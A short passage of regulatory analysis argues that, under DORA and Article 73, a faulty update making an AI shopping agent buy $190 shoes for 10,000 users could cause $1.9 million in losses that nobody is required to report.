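Many small losses could therefore go unreported. If a faulty update made an agent buy the wrong $190 shoes for 10,000 users, they would spend $1.9 million in total on shoes they did not want. The banks' systems would have worked correctly, so the banks would have no incident to report under DORA. DORA would not cover the agent's provider unless the provider was a financial firm, and Article 73 probably wouldn't require the provider to report either.
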